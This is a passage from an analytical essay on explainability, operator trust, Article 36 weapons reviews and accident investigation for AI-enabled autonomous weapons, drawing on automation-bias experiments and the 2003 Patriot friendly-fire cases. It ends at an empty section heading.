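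Wood also warns that explainability can invite misplaced trust. An army might assume that someone who trained on one explainable system can move to another with little retraining, or that anyone who reads the explanations attentively can operate the weapon without long practice. Explainability would then become a "check box" that clears a weapon for use. Wood presents this as a risk, not as something armies have already done. The risk is believable because explanations are cheaper than months of training, but whether it happens depends on how armies behave, which no argument about the nature of explanations can settle.

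### Handlers, dogs and practised teams

Wood instead wants close teamwork between particular people and particular machines, built up from the time the system is first trained. Wood models this on the combat assault dog, which is opaque but generally predictable to the handler who trained with it, who also knows when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand far better than the handler why dogs in general act as they do, but still be worse at predicting what this particular dog will do.

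Wood illustrates the point with a dog called Buddy, who has at least six distinct ways of sniffing. One means that Buddy has found food and is trying to reach it first, so the lead has to go on immediately, because some human food can kill a dog. A written guide might describe this sniffing as faster and more frantic than usual, but a stranger who has never seen Buddy's usual sniffing would have nothing to compare it with.

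A more serious example is Iran Air Flight 655. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the advanced Aegis combat system, mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood blames the crew's overconfidence in the system, its poor interface and a breakdown in communication between combat units, rather than opacity. He argues that making the software explainable would therefore not have addressed these problems.

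The disaster shows that an understandable system can still be part of a terrible mistake, but not that users can do without understanding. A poor interface is partly a failure to show the crew clearly what the system has found. The definition used here counts a live display that operators can follow as an explanation, so some of what Wood calls teamwork is good explanation.

Dogs are also an awkward comparison for munitions. A handler works with one dog for years, whereas a loitering munition destroys itself on its first successful attack, so its operator can only get to know the model series. This works better than it would with dogs because copies of the same software behave alike, but an update can change all of them at once. A dog also shows signs of doubt or excitement that people have had thousands of years to learn to read. A recogniser that is about to make a mistake may give no sign,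 or may report a confidence score of 0.95.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people who work with autonomous and opaque systems think of themselves as "handlers" instead of "users" or "deployers", and eventually treat the systems as collaborators. One purpose is to make responsibility clear. If a machine does something nobody ordered, its handler answers for it, much as a dog's handler would. Wood accepts that the comparison breaks down in places and treats it as a starting point.

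The paper also separates kinds of trust, using work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. They found that people who ask whether they can trust someone may be asking whether that person is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. A targeting system might find and hit vehicles reliably without accounting for nearby civilians. Another might strike less often because its designers built in restraint. Wood argues that it makes no sense to rank the two on a single scale of trustworthiness, and that trust also depends on the mission. Peacekeepers could reasonably distrust an attack drone that a regular army unit would consider excellent for fighting a similar army.

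This is probably the most useful part of the handler paper for commanders, because it shows that "our crews trust it" means little unless it specifies what they trust it to do. The new job title is less useful. Handlers can fairly take responsibility only if they have enough knowledge to foresee trouble and enough authority to refuse a mission, and the title doesn't give them either.

### Where a handler's experience runs out

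The main problem with relying on familiarity is that it covers only conditions like those the handler has already seen. A handler might have watched the tank recogniser on 300 summer exercises over grassland, where it was nearly always right. If the unit then moves to a snow-covered region in December, that experience gives the handler no reason to expect failure and may well encourage confidence. An engineer who has never seen the weapon fly, but knows that half of the recogniser's score comes from the ground, would expect trouble straight away.

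High test accuracy can mislead an army choosing between systems. Among the radar-image networks that Li and colleagues examined, the one with the highest test accuracy also relied most on the background, so its accuracy could fall the most if the terrain changed.

Wood could reply that the argument assumes developers who act in good faith, test in many situations and look hard for problems. Such developers would have tried the recogniser in snow, and the handler would have trained there. But they can't test every combination of conditions. Five kinds of ground, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and ten types of vehicle already make 600 combinations, without counting camouflage or damage. Knowing which cues the model uses helps testers choose the combinations most likely to go wrong and warn about places where nobody has tested yet.

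Knowledge of cues is also incomplete, because an engineer who has found that the recogniser relies on mud may have missed other cues. Someone still has to measure how often the recogniser will fail in snow, since knowing about the mud doesn't give a failure rate. The finding is best turned into a short instruction for the handler, such as "don't use this over snow until we have tested it there".

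Wood is therefore largely right that engineers should be the ones to work with explanations directly. But the further claim that the value of explanations is "just not on the battlefield" goes too far. A commander who keeps the weapon away from snow because of what engineers found in a laboratory has benefited from an explanation, even without seeing a heat map.

### When people follow bad advice

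All of this assumes that users act sensibly on what they know. Psychologists have found that they may instead show automation bias, relying on an automated system more than its reliability justifies, or algorithm aversion, rejecting its advice when the evidence favours following it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable people to make obvious errors. Their cases include Army and Navy air defence, airliners and Tesla's driver-assistance system.

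In experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilian allies. Participants then saw one photograph again without its symbol, and said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. Each person did this twelve times.

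The robot's opinion was random, and it contradicted the participant half the time. It had introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the final decisions were theirs. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The first experiment used students and a life-sized humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen. The second took place online with three versions of a virtual robot.

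| | Students (135) | Online participants (423) |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

People gave up good answers for random ones, even after a general warning that the robot could be wrong. Making the robot less human barely helped. Online participants changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with the talking humanoid, and in 65.1% with a machine that gave its opinions in a text box. Weapon displays look more like the text box, so their designers have little reason to expect operators to do much better. Participants were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

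Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and measured by accuracy it was, but the participants behaved more reasonably than the word suggests. Those who gave way had started out unsure, with an average confidence of about 50 out of 100. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Nobody told participants after each round who had been right, so they had little chance to learn how often the robot was right. A perfect robot would have contradicted the average student in about three of the twelve rounds, because students got 28% of their first answers wrong. The random robot did so in six, a difference few people would notice while trying to remember symbols.

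The researchers suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only on request. Earlier work found that such measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. But participants in the robot experiments gave their own answer before the robot gave its opinion, and most still changed it. An armed force that requires operators to record their own judgement first should not expect that rule to be enough.

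### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn ran a larger experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the suggestion was correct. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.

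Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure is not directly comparable with the much higher rates in the robot experiments, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant's first answer. If about half the suggestions contradicted the first answer, as the design implies, participants changed their answer in at most 46% of disagreements.

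People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. The researchers combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index, and estimated that people at the bottom of it changed their answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those at the top. This suggests that a short introduction to AI during training could make soldiers more inclined to follow a machine. However, the researchers measured people's backgrounds and did not assign them, so people who know more about AI may differ in other ways too. Knowing about AI in general is also different from knowing what one particular weapon gets wrong.

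Horowitz and Kahn interpret the fall in switching at the top as more appropriate reliance. The switching rate alone can't establish that, because people should change a wrong answer when they get good advice. Someone who ignored all advice would have a switching rate of zero but would also reject every correct suggestion.

Among people who received AI advice, describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by only about 1.7 percentage points, while a harder task raised it by about 3.5. Such assurances are common in military documents but may have little effect on how much operators rely on a system.

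### What explanations did for military users

Neither of those experiments gave participants explanations, but a study with 2,015 Israeli military personnel did. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), researchers built a close replica of an AI system that supports targeting decisions and tested its effect in two experiments. Contrary to the usual fear, they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when an attack threatened high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced this aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

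This is the best evidence so far that explanations affect how military users decide. It also shows that operators may override a machine that is right, so commanders can't assume that the only danger is automation bias, where operators trust the machine too much. Overriding a correct recommendation against a strike can also get people killed.

Whether less aversion is an improvement depends on which recommendations people become more willing to accept. Suppose officers accept 60% of a system's correct recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. If explanations raise these figures to 80% and 60%, aversion has fallen, but the officers follow more bad advice and are no better at telling it from good advice. If the figures become 80% and 20%, the explanations have helped them tell the two apart. The Israeli study found more thoughtful evaluation, which suggests the second outcome, but confirming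 it would require separate results for correct and wrong recommendations.

The finding is mixed evidence for Wood's worry about misplaced trust. Explanations made people more willing to use the system, as Wood feared, but they also made people think harder rather than just tick a box. The experiments tested individuals at a screen, so they don't show whether an army that buys explainable software will cut its training.

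### Showing people how reliable the system is

A display can show how likely a recommendation is to be right instead of explaining it. Canadian defence researchers tried this with aids for identifying friend and foe. In a typical system of this kind, a device on a soldier's rifle sends a signal to the person in its sights, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the person might be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. The soldier has to judge how strongly the missing reply suggests that the person is not a friend, which depends on how often transponders fail.

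Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarizes three experiments on reliability that a University of Toronto team led by Greg Jamieson ran for the project. Participants used the aid according to how much they trusted it, but their trust did not necessarily match its reliability. In the third experiment, the display showed reliability through a graphic that visibly degraded. Participants' sensitivity improved, meaning that they became better at telling one type of target from another. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display integrated the information instead of showing it separately.

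Better sensitivity is more valuable than a change in trust. A soldier who simply becomes more cautious will shoot fewer friends but also fewer enemies, while one with better sensitivity can make fewer mistakes of both kinds. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the vague assurance of "extensive testing and training" had little effect on people, while a visible measure of reliability helped them use the aid better.

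The displayed reliability figure has to be right for the conditions. A figure measured on a clear day at a test range could mislead an operator in smoke, and the operator has no quick way to check it. A warning that the recogniser depends on the ground as a cue could at least help the operator judge when to stop believing the figure. It therefore works best to give operators a reliability figure for conditions that testers have measured and a warning about the recogniser's cues for those they haven't.

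### From a laboratory task to an attack

None of these tasks is very close to releasing an autonomous weapon. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military identification procedures and was not especially stressful. Their participants were students and members of the public, who could look at the final picture for as long as they liked. Horowitz and Kahn imposed time limits, and argue that ordinary people can fairly stand in for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft. But junior personnel are trained, and they decide in a team, under orders, with their own lives possibly at stake. The Israeli experiments come closer because they used military participants and a realistic system, though that system advised people and did not select and attack targets by itself.

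*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports a more realistic experiment, in which twelve military police soldiers fired live rounds at friendly and threat targets while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Their rifles carried an identification aid that was right either always or 60% of the time. Both visibility and the aid's reliability had statistically significant effects. Live fire adds some of the pressure that a computer task lacks, but twelve people are too few to reveal much about how soldiers differ.

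Armies could in theory run such studies during exercises. The Canadian project planned a field evaluation of its models of how soldiers identify targets, but had to drop it. Bryant explains that exercises have their own training goals, and organisers are reluctant to rearrange them for a controlled comparison. The project considered a 2008 exercise at a US air base in Florida, but the forward air controllers, who were key decision-makers, were helping to run the exercise and so contributed no data.

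The results probably look more favourable than they would for autonomous weapons, because neither experiment made the machine's choice the default. Participants in the aircraft task could keep their first answer, and those in the robot task had to answer a second time. With an autonomous weapon, the machine's choice stands if the operator does nothing. The operator may also see the target only through the weapon's own camera, and so have no independent view to check that choice against. If people defer to a machine when they have to choose its answer themselves, they may well defer more often when agreeing requires no action.

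The experiments also concentrate on the moment when explanations can help least. They ask people to judge one recommendation at a time, as an operator does. They don't test a commander who learns the day before an attack that a recogniser depends on mud, and then has to choose a place and a time limit. Researchers could test this with a map exercise. They could give every commander the same accuracy figures, tell only half of them about the mud, and compare how often each group keeps the munition out of the wet valley.

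## What legal reviewers and investigators need

A commander will know that a recogniser depends on mud only if somebody discovers this before the attack and tells them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to review every new weapon, which gives them a formal occasion to look for such problems. When an attack goes wrong, an investigator must re-examine the same evidence. Reviewers and investigators usually have more time than operators to study detailed explanations, but they depend on what other people chose to test and record.

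### The review under Article 36

The duty requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out such reviews. The true number may be higher, since most reviews are secret.

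The United States and Israel haven't joined the Protocol, but both review their weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Buchan argues that every state still has a narrower duty to check a weapon before fielding it, because all states must ensure respect for the law of armed conflict and can hardly do that without such a check.

A state can assign the legal review of a weapon to a committee, an official or even a commander with a legal adviser. The reviewer first looks for a rule that specifically bans or restricts the weapon, such as the ban on poison, and then applies general rules such as distinction. The evidence includes test results, computer models, technical specifications and, for a trained system, an account of how the developers trained it. Reviewers need to understand what engineers tell them, but they don't have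 to be engineers themselves. A state that buys a weapon must also do its own review and can't rely on the manufacturer's assurances, so it needs access to the manufacturer's evidence.

Ethicists have no guaranteed place in this process, because Article 36 requires only a legal assessment. Some lawyers would bring ethics in through the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Buchan reads the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules rather than a separate test.

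The reviewer assesses the normal or expected use of a weapon, not every possible misuse. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it works well enough. A single verdict of "lawful" or "unlawful" would be less useful, because whether using the vehicle is lawful could depend on the conditions that day.

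The conditions a reviewer can place on a weapon's use are limited by what its testers recorded. If the testers of a tank recogniser noted the weather but not the state of the ground, a reviewer would have no basis for writing "do not use on churned mud".

### Why good test results may not be enough

Buchan describes several ways AI makes legal review harder. Because neural networks are often opaque, a good record of telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". Incomplete or biased training data can make a weapon unpredictable in unfamiliar places. A weapon that keeps learning may develop behaviour that nobody tested. An enemy may tamper with the software, or alter the appearance of a school bus so that the system misidentifies it as a military transport.

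A network that gets 98% of its test pictures right has found something that works in those pictures, but the reviewer needs to know whether it will work elsewhere. A reviewer who saw only the accuracy of the best radar-image network in Li and colleagues' study might have approved it for any terrain. If the reviewer had also known how heavily the network relied on the background, they could have limited it to ground like that of the test site until somebody had tested it on other terrain.

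According to Buchan, technical experts must convince the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict the weapon to defensive use or stable surroundings, or require direct human control at all times. Under constant direct control, the weapon would probably no longer be autonomous. If no condition is adequate, the reviewer must reject the weapon. Whether the law itself requires explainability is a separate question.

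Reviewers may also have less time for this work than they used to. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that many armed forces are under pressure to buy and field AI faster, and that states are trying different ways to make sure the AI is lawful, safe and reliable.

### The costs of opacity, stage by stage

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, trace what an opaque model costs during development, before deployment and after an attack.

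During development, the state has to establish that the weapon isn't indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its users can direct it at specific military objectives. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because nobody could direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. Testers can measure how widely a rocket scatters. The equivalent for a trained recogniser is the range of things it mistakes for a target, which nobody can list fully in advance.

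Kwik and Van Engers compare explanations at this stage to the working students show in an exam. A teacher who sees only correct answers can't tell whether a student understood the method, and testers who see only correct classifications have the same problem. They want developers to build in interpretability early, while engineers can still correct faults and warn users about the rest. No weapon has ever been perfectly accurate, and they accept that the law doesn't require it.

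Legal tests applied before an attack, such as proportionality, depend on what the commander expects to happen. A commander using an ordinary missile thinks about wind, visibility and distance, but an AI weapon also requires thinking about how it will respond to a crowd or to an enemy trying to deceive it. Kwik and Van Engers think it is enough for commanders to have a reasonable grasp of how the weapon will work in the situation, supported by simple restrictions from the review, without studying the algorithm in the field. Wood's argument supports a similar division of labour.

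After an unlawful attack, the state has to keep it from happening again and, for the most serious violations, prosecute those responsible. An opaque weapon makes both harder. If an army has the same software in 200 munitions and can't find out why one of them hit a farm lorry, it must either withdraw all 200 or risk another mistake.

In a prosecution, the court would have to establish intent. Kwik and Van Engers discuss *United States v. Coscia*, a US case about a trader whose software manipulated a market by placing false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that the trader had asked for that function. Intent would have been much harder to prove if the trader had asked only for maximum profit and the software had learned to place false orders by itself.

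Opacity can also make causation hard to establish. If a gust of wind pushes a missile into a block of flats, the person who fired it has still caused the deaths, as long as a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. When nobody can discover what made an autonomous weapon strike, a court may be unable to decide whether anyone could have foreseen it. Kwik and Van Engers warn that designers and users could then escape responsibility because the weapon's opacity kept them ignorant.

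A commander who knows that a weapon is opaque, and that nobody has tested it near villages, already knows that using it there is risky, so chosen ignorance of how it will behave is a poor excuse. Knowing the risk may not be enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court, which generally requires that the accused knew the violation "will occur in the ordinary course of events". It could still justify disciplinary action, and a state may be responsible for a breach even when no individual is guilty of a crime.

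Kwik and Van Engers conclude that a state arguably can't use a fully opaque weapon and fully comply with the law. A weapon that uses a large neural network isn't necessarily fully opaque, because masking and similar experiments can reveal some of what the network relies on. The argument is therefore strongest against an army that fields a network without examining it, and much weaker against one that has tested the network thoroughly, knows its main cues and restricts its use accordingly.

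### When a weapon outruns its review

Test results apply to the version that was tested, but some systems can keep learning after deployment by adjusting their weights in response to sensor data. If a reviewer approves a munition on Monday and it learns from fifty flights during the week, by Friday it will differ somewhat from the version in the test report.

*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) reports the concern that changes to a model's weights during use could invalidate a review as soon as anyone uses the system. Kwik considers the concern valid but often overstated, because changing individual weights doesn't fundamentally alter how a model behaves. That is true of a single weight, but many small changes can add up. If the firing threshold is 0.80 and a certain kind of lorry scores 0.79, an upward drift of 0.01 would make every such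 lorry a target.

Deliberate retraining can cause trouble too. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the sensors of autonomous weapons stop recognising them. The army has to update its software, perhaps within hours. Suppose its engineers add pictures of tanks with tyres to the training set and then run both versions on the same 1,000 test pictures:

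| Result | Old version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tanks recognised, out of 400 | 390 | 390 |
| Tanks with tyres recognised, out of 200 | 100 | 180 |
| Lorries mistaken for tanks, out of 400 | 4 | 12 |
| Correct answers, out of 1,000 | 886 | 958 |

The update raises overall accuracy from 88.6% to 95.8% but also triples the number of lorries the weapon would attack. An engineer under pressure to find the tanks might report only the gain in accuracy.

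States and lawyers differ on when a change requires a new review. Buchan would require one only for a material change, such as altering defensive software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks, but not for making a drone lighter to save fuel. Australia intends to extend review throughout an autonomous weapon's life. The US directive on these weapons requires a new review if changes to the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take a weapon substantially outside what reviewers approved.

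Tripling the mistakes about lorries is surely a material change, but nobody would know without repeating the lorry test. A sensible rule would therefore be to repeat a fixed set of tests after every update, and to send the weapon back to the lawyers if errors that endanger civilians have increased. A rule based on the size of the software change could miss such an increase, because a small change can have a large effect.

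### Reviewing a weapon again after it is in use

Sometimes people learn something new about a weapon that hasn't changed. Kwik imagines a month-long operation in which autonomous drones kill several civilians because the system misidentifies a regional clothing pattern viewed from a particular angle. The fault was there from the start, but careful testing hadn't revealed it. Most rules on repeat reviews wouldn't apply, since neither the drones nor their surroundings had changed.

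Kwik proposes treating every approval as provisional. The state would keep collecting data from deployments and revise its legal assessment when the data justified it, much as regulators do with drugs. In the drone case, reviewers might ban the drones from regions where people wear such clothing. Belgium's rules already provide for another evaluation when relevant information appears after a review, and the campaign group Article 36 (2016) has suggested that new evidence of harm should trigger one.

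Kwik expects a formal review would probably take longer than the month in which the drones were killing people. In the second part of the proposal, units therefore monitor the results of their attacks and share them during the operation. A platoon commander who sees one mistaken strike may well blame bad luck, but an officer who reads six such reports from different platoons can see that the victims were dressed alike and ground the drones before any engineer has identified the angle involved.

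A repeat review depends on armies finding out whom they have hit. Kwik cites Hathaway and Khan's finding that US assessments after attacks were often slow and incomplete, and focused mostly on whether the attack had achieved its military aim. An army that counts destroyed vehicles but not dead civilians would lack evidence that a repeat review needs.

The scheme also faces the legal objection that Article 36 requires states to assess a weapon by the time they adopt it, so they can't field one to find out whether it is lawful. Kwik concedes that the wording offers little support for a continuing duty to review, and presents the scheme as a recommendation, not existing law. Its later reviews would also come on top of a full initial review. If a weapon's software stays fixed after approval, they only add a safeguard, so the objection has little force.

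A weapon that learns in the field is harder to review, because the version that will carry out the attacks doesn't yet exist when the reviewer approves it. Field reviews would have to cover some of what the initial review would normally cover. That seems defensible only if the initial review has covered everything the learning could change. A munition that learns to save fuel by choosing better routes within its approved area might pass, since the way it identifies targets stays the same. One that can learn new ways to recognize a tank should not pass unless its designers can limit what it learns tightly enough for testers to examine the worst case.

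Armies could also let munitions collect data without learning from it. Engineers would retrain the model at a base, run the fixed tests and release a new version that can't change in flight. The enemy with the tyres would gain hours or days. That delay is probably worth accepting near villages, but the crew of a ship under missile attack might not have time to wait.

Neither proposal protects the first people killed by a hidden fault. Kwik accepts that some initial failures may be unavoidable, and aims to stop them from recurring. The prospect of a later review therefore doesn't justify a less thorough first review.

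### What a weapon should record

Kwik suggests that design standards could require AI systems to log every input and output, much as an airliner's flight recorder stores data for accident investigators. An investigator of an autonomous strike would need at least the following:

| Record | What the investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | See what the weapon had in view, and run the model again with parts of the scene altered |
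| Exact software version, including weights | Test the model that made the decision, not a later one |
| Scores and threshold, including those for objects it passed over | Find out how close the decision was, and whether other lorries nearly became targets |
| Limits on area, time and target type, and who set them | Compare the strike with the commander's orders |
| What the operator saw and did, with times | Judge whether the operator had a real chance to stop the strike |

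A munition that destroys itself has to transmit these records before impact, and it may lose the last few seconds if the enemy is jamming the radio link. A weapon that learns must also save a copy of its weights whenever they change, or nobody can reconstruct the version that fired.

Even a complete log leaves out what people meant and what they knew. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked on the Patriot system for more than 35 years, gives an example in *Patriot Wars* (2017) from the second of the two Patriot accidents in the 2003 Iraq War. After a battery had shot down a British Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing. Then a display showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, which investigators later blamed on radar interference. A battalion-level officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

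The officer meant the order only to get the launchers ready, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F-18 instead. In a log, the order followed by the launch would look like a command to fire. Investigators could establish what the order was supposed to do only by questioning the officer. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

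In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis on the Tornado case, McCarthy (2013) warns against accounts that consist only of a chain of events, which often stop at an operator's mistake. McCarthy uses a method by the engineer Nancy Leveson that examines what information each person had, why their decision made sense to them, and what the level above them should have done to prevent it. To apply this method, investigators need training records, orders and test reports as well as the log.

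These documents matter because responsibility depends on what each person knew or could have known. Suppose a munition attacks a lorry because of the mud around it. If the developer found the problem but left it out of the test report, neither the reviewer nor the commander could easily have known. If the reviewer wrote "do not use after rain" and the commander launched in a storm, the commander took the risk. If nobody knew because nobody had tested on wet ground, investigators have to ask who should have ordered the test. They can fairly call the strike an accident only if careful testing would probably have missed the fault too. An investigator may therefore learn more from a dated record of who received which warning than from the score of 0.84.

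### The loss of Tornado ZG710

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot missile destroyed an RAF Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew members. The aircraft was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The system tracked the Tornado but displayed it with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment queried the aircraft but received no automatic reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It relied on the system's classification and launched a missile in what it believed was self-defence.

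The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, and the US Army shared information from its own investigations. It identified eight contributory factors. Some findings required an account of how the Patriot computer classified objects, while others rested on evidence about people, equipment and procedure:

| Factor | What the board found | Did this depend on the classification rules? |
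|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado fitted them | Yes |
| Rules of engagement | They were too weak to prevent an attack on a misclassified friendly aircraft | Partly |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Partly |
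| The battery's isolation | Its communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider air picture | No |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the IFF modes | No |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and a reply would have prevented the classification | Partly |
| Routes and airspace control | Planning and communication broke down, and the return route took no account of the Patriot batteries | No |
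| Instructions | They misled aircrew about flying without IFF | No |

The board used the word "autonomous" to mean that the battery was operating without its usual links to headquarters, not that the machine was choosing targets alone.

The finding on training needed both kinds of evidence. Training records and witnesses could show that crews learned to fire quickly. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. To reach that conclusion, investigators had to know which flight paths the computer classified as a missile's.

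Because people had programmed the classification criteria, the board could compare them with the Tornado's flight and conclude that they should have been much tighter, given the missiles Iraq was known to have. A trained network would have had no list of criteria to read. Investigators would have needed the recorded radar data and the exact model to replay the flight with a steeper descent or a later turn. That might have shown when the classification would change, but not which rule to tighten.

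According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command instead attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF. It found that the crew had followed procedures and not been negligent, and nobody faced charges or discipline. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed the wide criteria and the rules of engagement alongside the IFF fault.

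These accounts are compatible, since a crew can follow procedures that are themselves part of the problem, but they imply different repairs. The RAF should fix its aircraft if the main cause was the IFF fault, while the US Army should change the Patriot if it was the criteria. The British ministry's published recommendations include a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and an IFF check after each take-off. Britain didn't control the Patriot software that had misidentified its aircraft, so the recommendations for the Patriot itself were limited to sending the report to the US investigators and asking liaison officers to follow up.

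The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the whole campaign and found "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes" of the friendly-fire incidents. It could still identify a mismatch between the system and the setting. The Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With about 60 Patriot units in the area, there were possibly millions of occasions when a unit could observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to shoot down two aircraft.

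The crew could hardly have worked this out in a minute, but their superiors had years of warning. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises. Hawley's early work on the Patriot had supported the view that its automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because its algorithms handled ambiguous cases poorly. In 1992, Hawley urged the Army to be cautious with that mode, without success. The Army later changed its training and added more oversight of firing decisions, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests.

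Kwik and Van Engers cite the Patriot as a case in which developers paid too little attention to finding weaknesses, so operators never heard about them. Hawley's account suggests that the Army also failed to act on the general weakness after its own people had found it. Better explanations would not have fixed that failure. However, Hawley's warnings were about automation in general, and a busy organisation can easily put such warnings aside. It would have been harder to ignore a warning that a jet descending towards Ali Al Salem without working IFF would look like an incoming missile, and planners could have acted on it by moving the route.

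## Whether law and policy set a minimum of explainability

No treaty on the conduct of war mentions explainability, so an army that ignores a warning about its weapon, or never looks for the fault, may break no explicit rule about explanation. Lawyers and diplomats disagree about whether existing duties require explainability. States also disagree about whether to write a new rule, and in September 2026 they removed the word from a UN text that had contained it for most of the summer.

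### What the existing duties imply

Pakistan argued that existing duties imply a need for explainability when the UN expert group debated the draft, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The draft asked people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that using it would comply with the law. Pakistan argued that they can do this only if the weapon is predictable, and that their judgement means little unless the weapon is also reliable enough to behave consistently as they anticipated. The draft also required individual accountability and effective investigations, which Pakistan argued are impossible after an attack without traceability and explainability.

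The United States replied in the same debate that no norm in the law of armed conflict creates an abstract requirement to understand a weapon. The rules on attacks apply whatever technology the attacker uses. The US delegation was willing to work with some of the terms if the text tied them to distinction, proportionality and precautions, and it proposed that states test weapons to assess their reliability. On this view, the law requires a weapon's effects to be foreseeable, and testing can make them foreseeable without an explanation of why the weapon behaves as it does.

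The American position is closer to the wording of the law. A commander may fire a missile without knowing how its fuse works. But if an army moves a tank recogniser from a dry range to a wet farming valley, someone needs a reason to believe that the test results still hold there. Unless the army tests it again in the valley, that reason has to be some account of what the recogniser responds to. Existing law therefore seems to require explanation in some settings and not in others. It would require very little for a radar-homing missile used over the kind of sea where its makers tested it.

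The duty to take feasible precautions, which includes verifying targets, also supports the same conclusion. If an army has the model, the test pictures and the engineers, masking experiments are feasible, and never running them arguably leaves a check undone. The duty would require more testing as the methods became cheaper. It would require the army to look for faults, but not guarantee that it found them. The duty also falls on the people who plan attacks, while developers would usually run the experiments, perhaps years earlier. A lawyer would therefore have to use the weapons review to get developers to run them.

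Pakistan's point about investigations is weaker than its point about prediction. A state that keeps the sensor data and the exact version of the model can often discover why a weapon struck, even if nobody can interpret the network. Turkey raised the separate problem of criminal responsibility. It considers the law unsettled on which individual is responsible when a machine selects and attacks a target without human intervention, and it didn't want the text to prejudge the answer. The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, replied that this difficulty was why the draft included terms such as traceability. Good records would help a court establish what happened and who knew what, but they wouldn't settle which of those people is legally responsible.

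### Two proposals for a new rule

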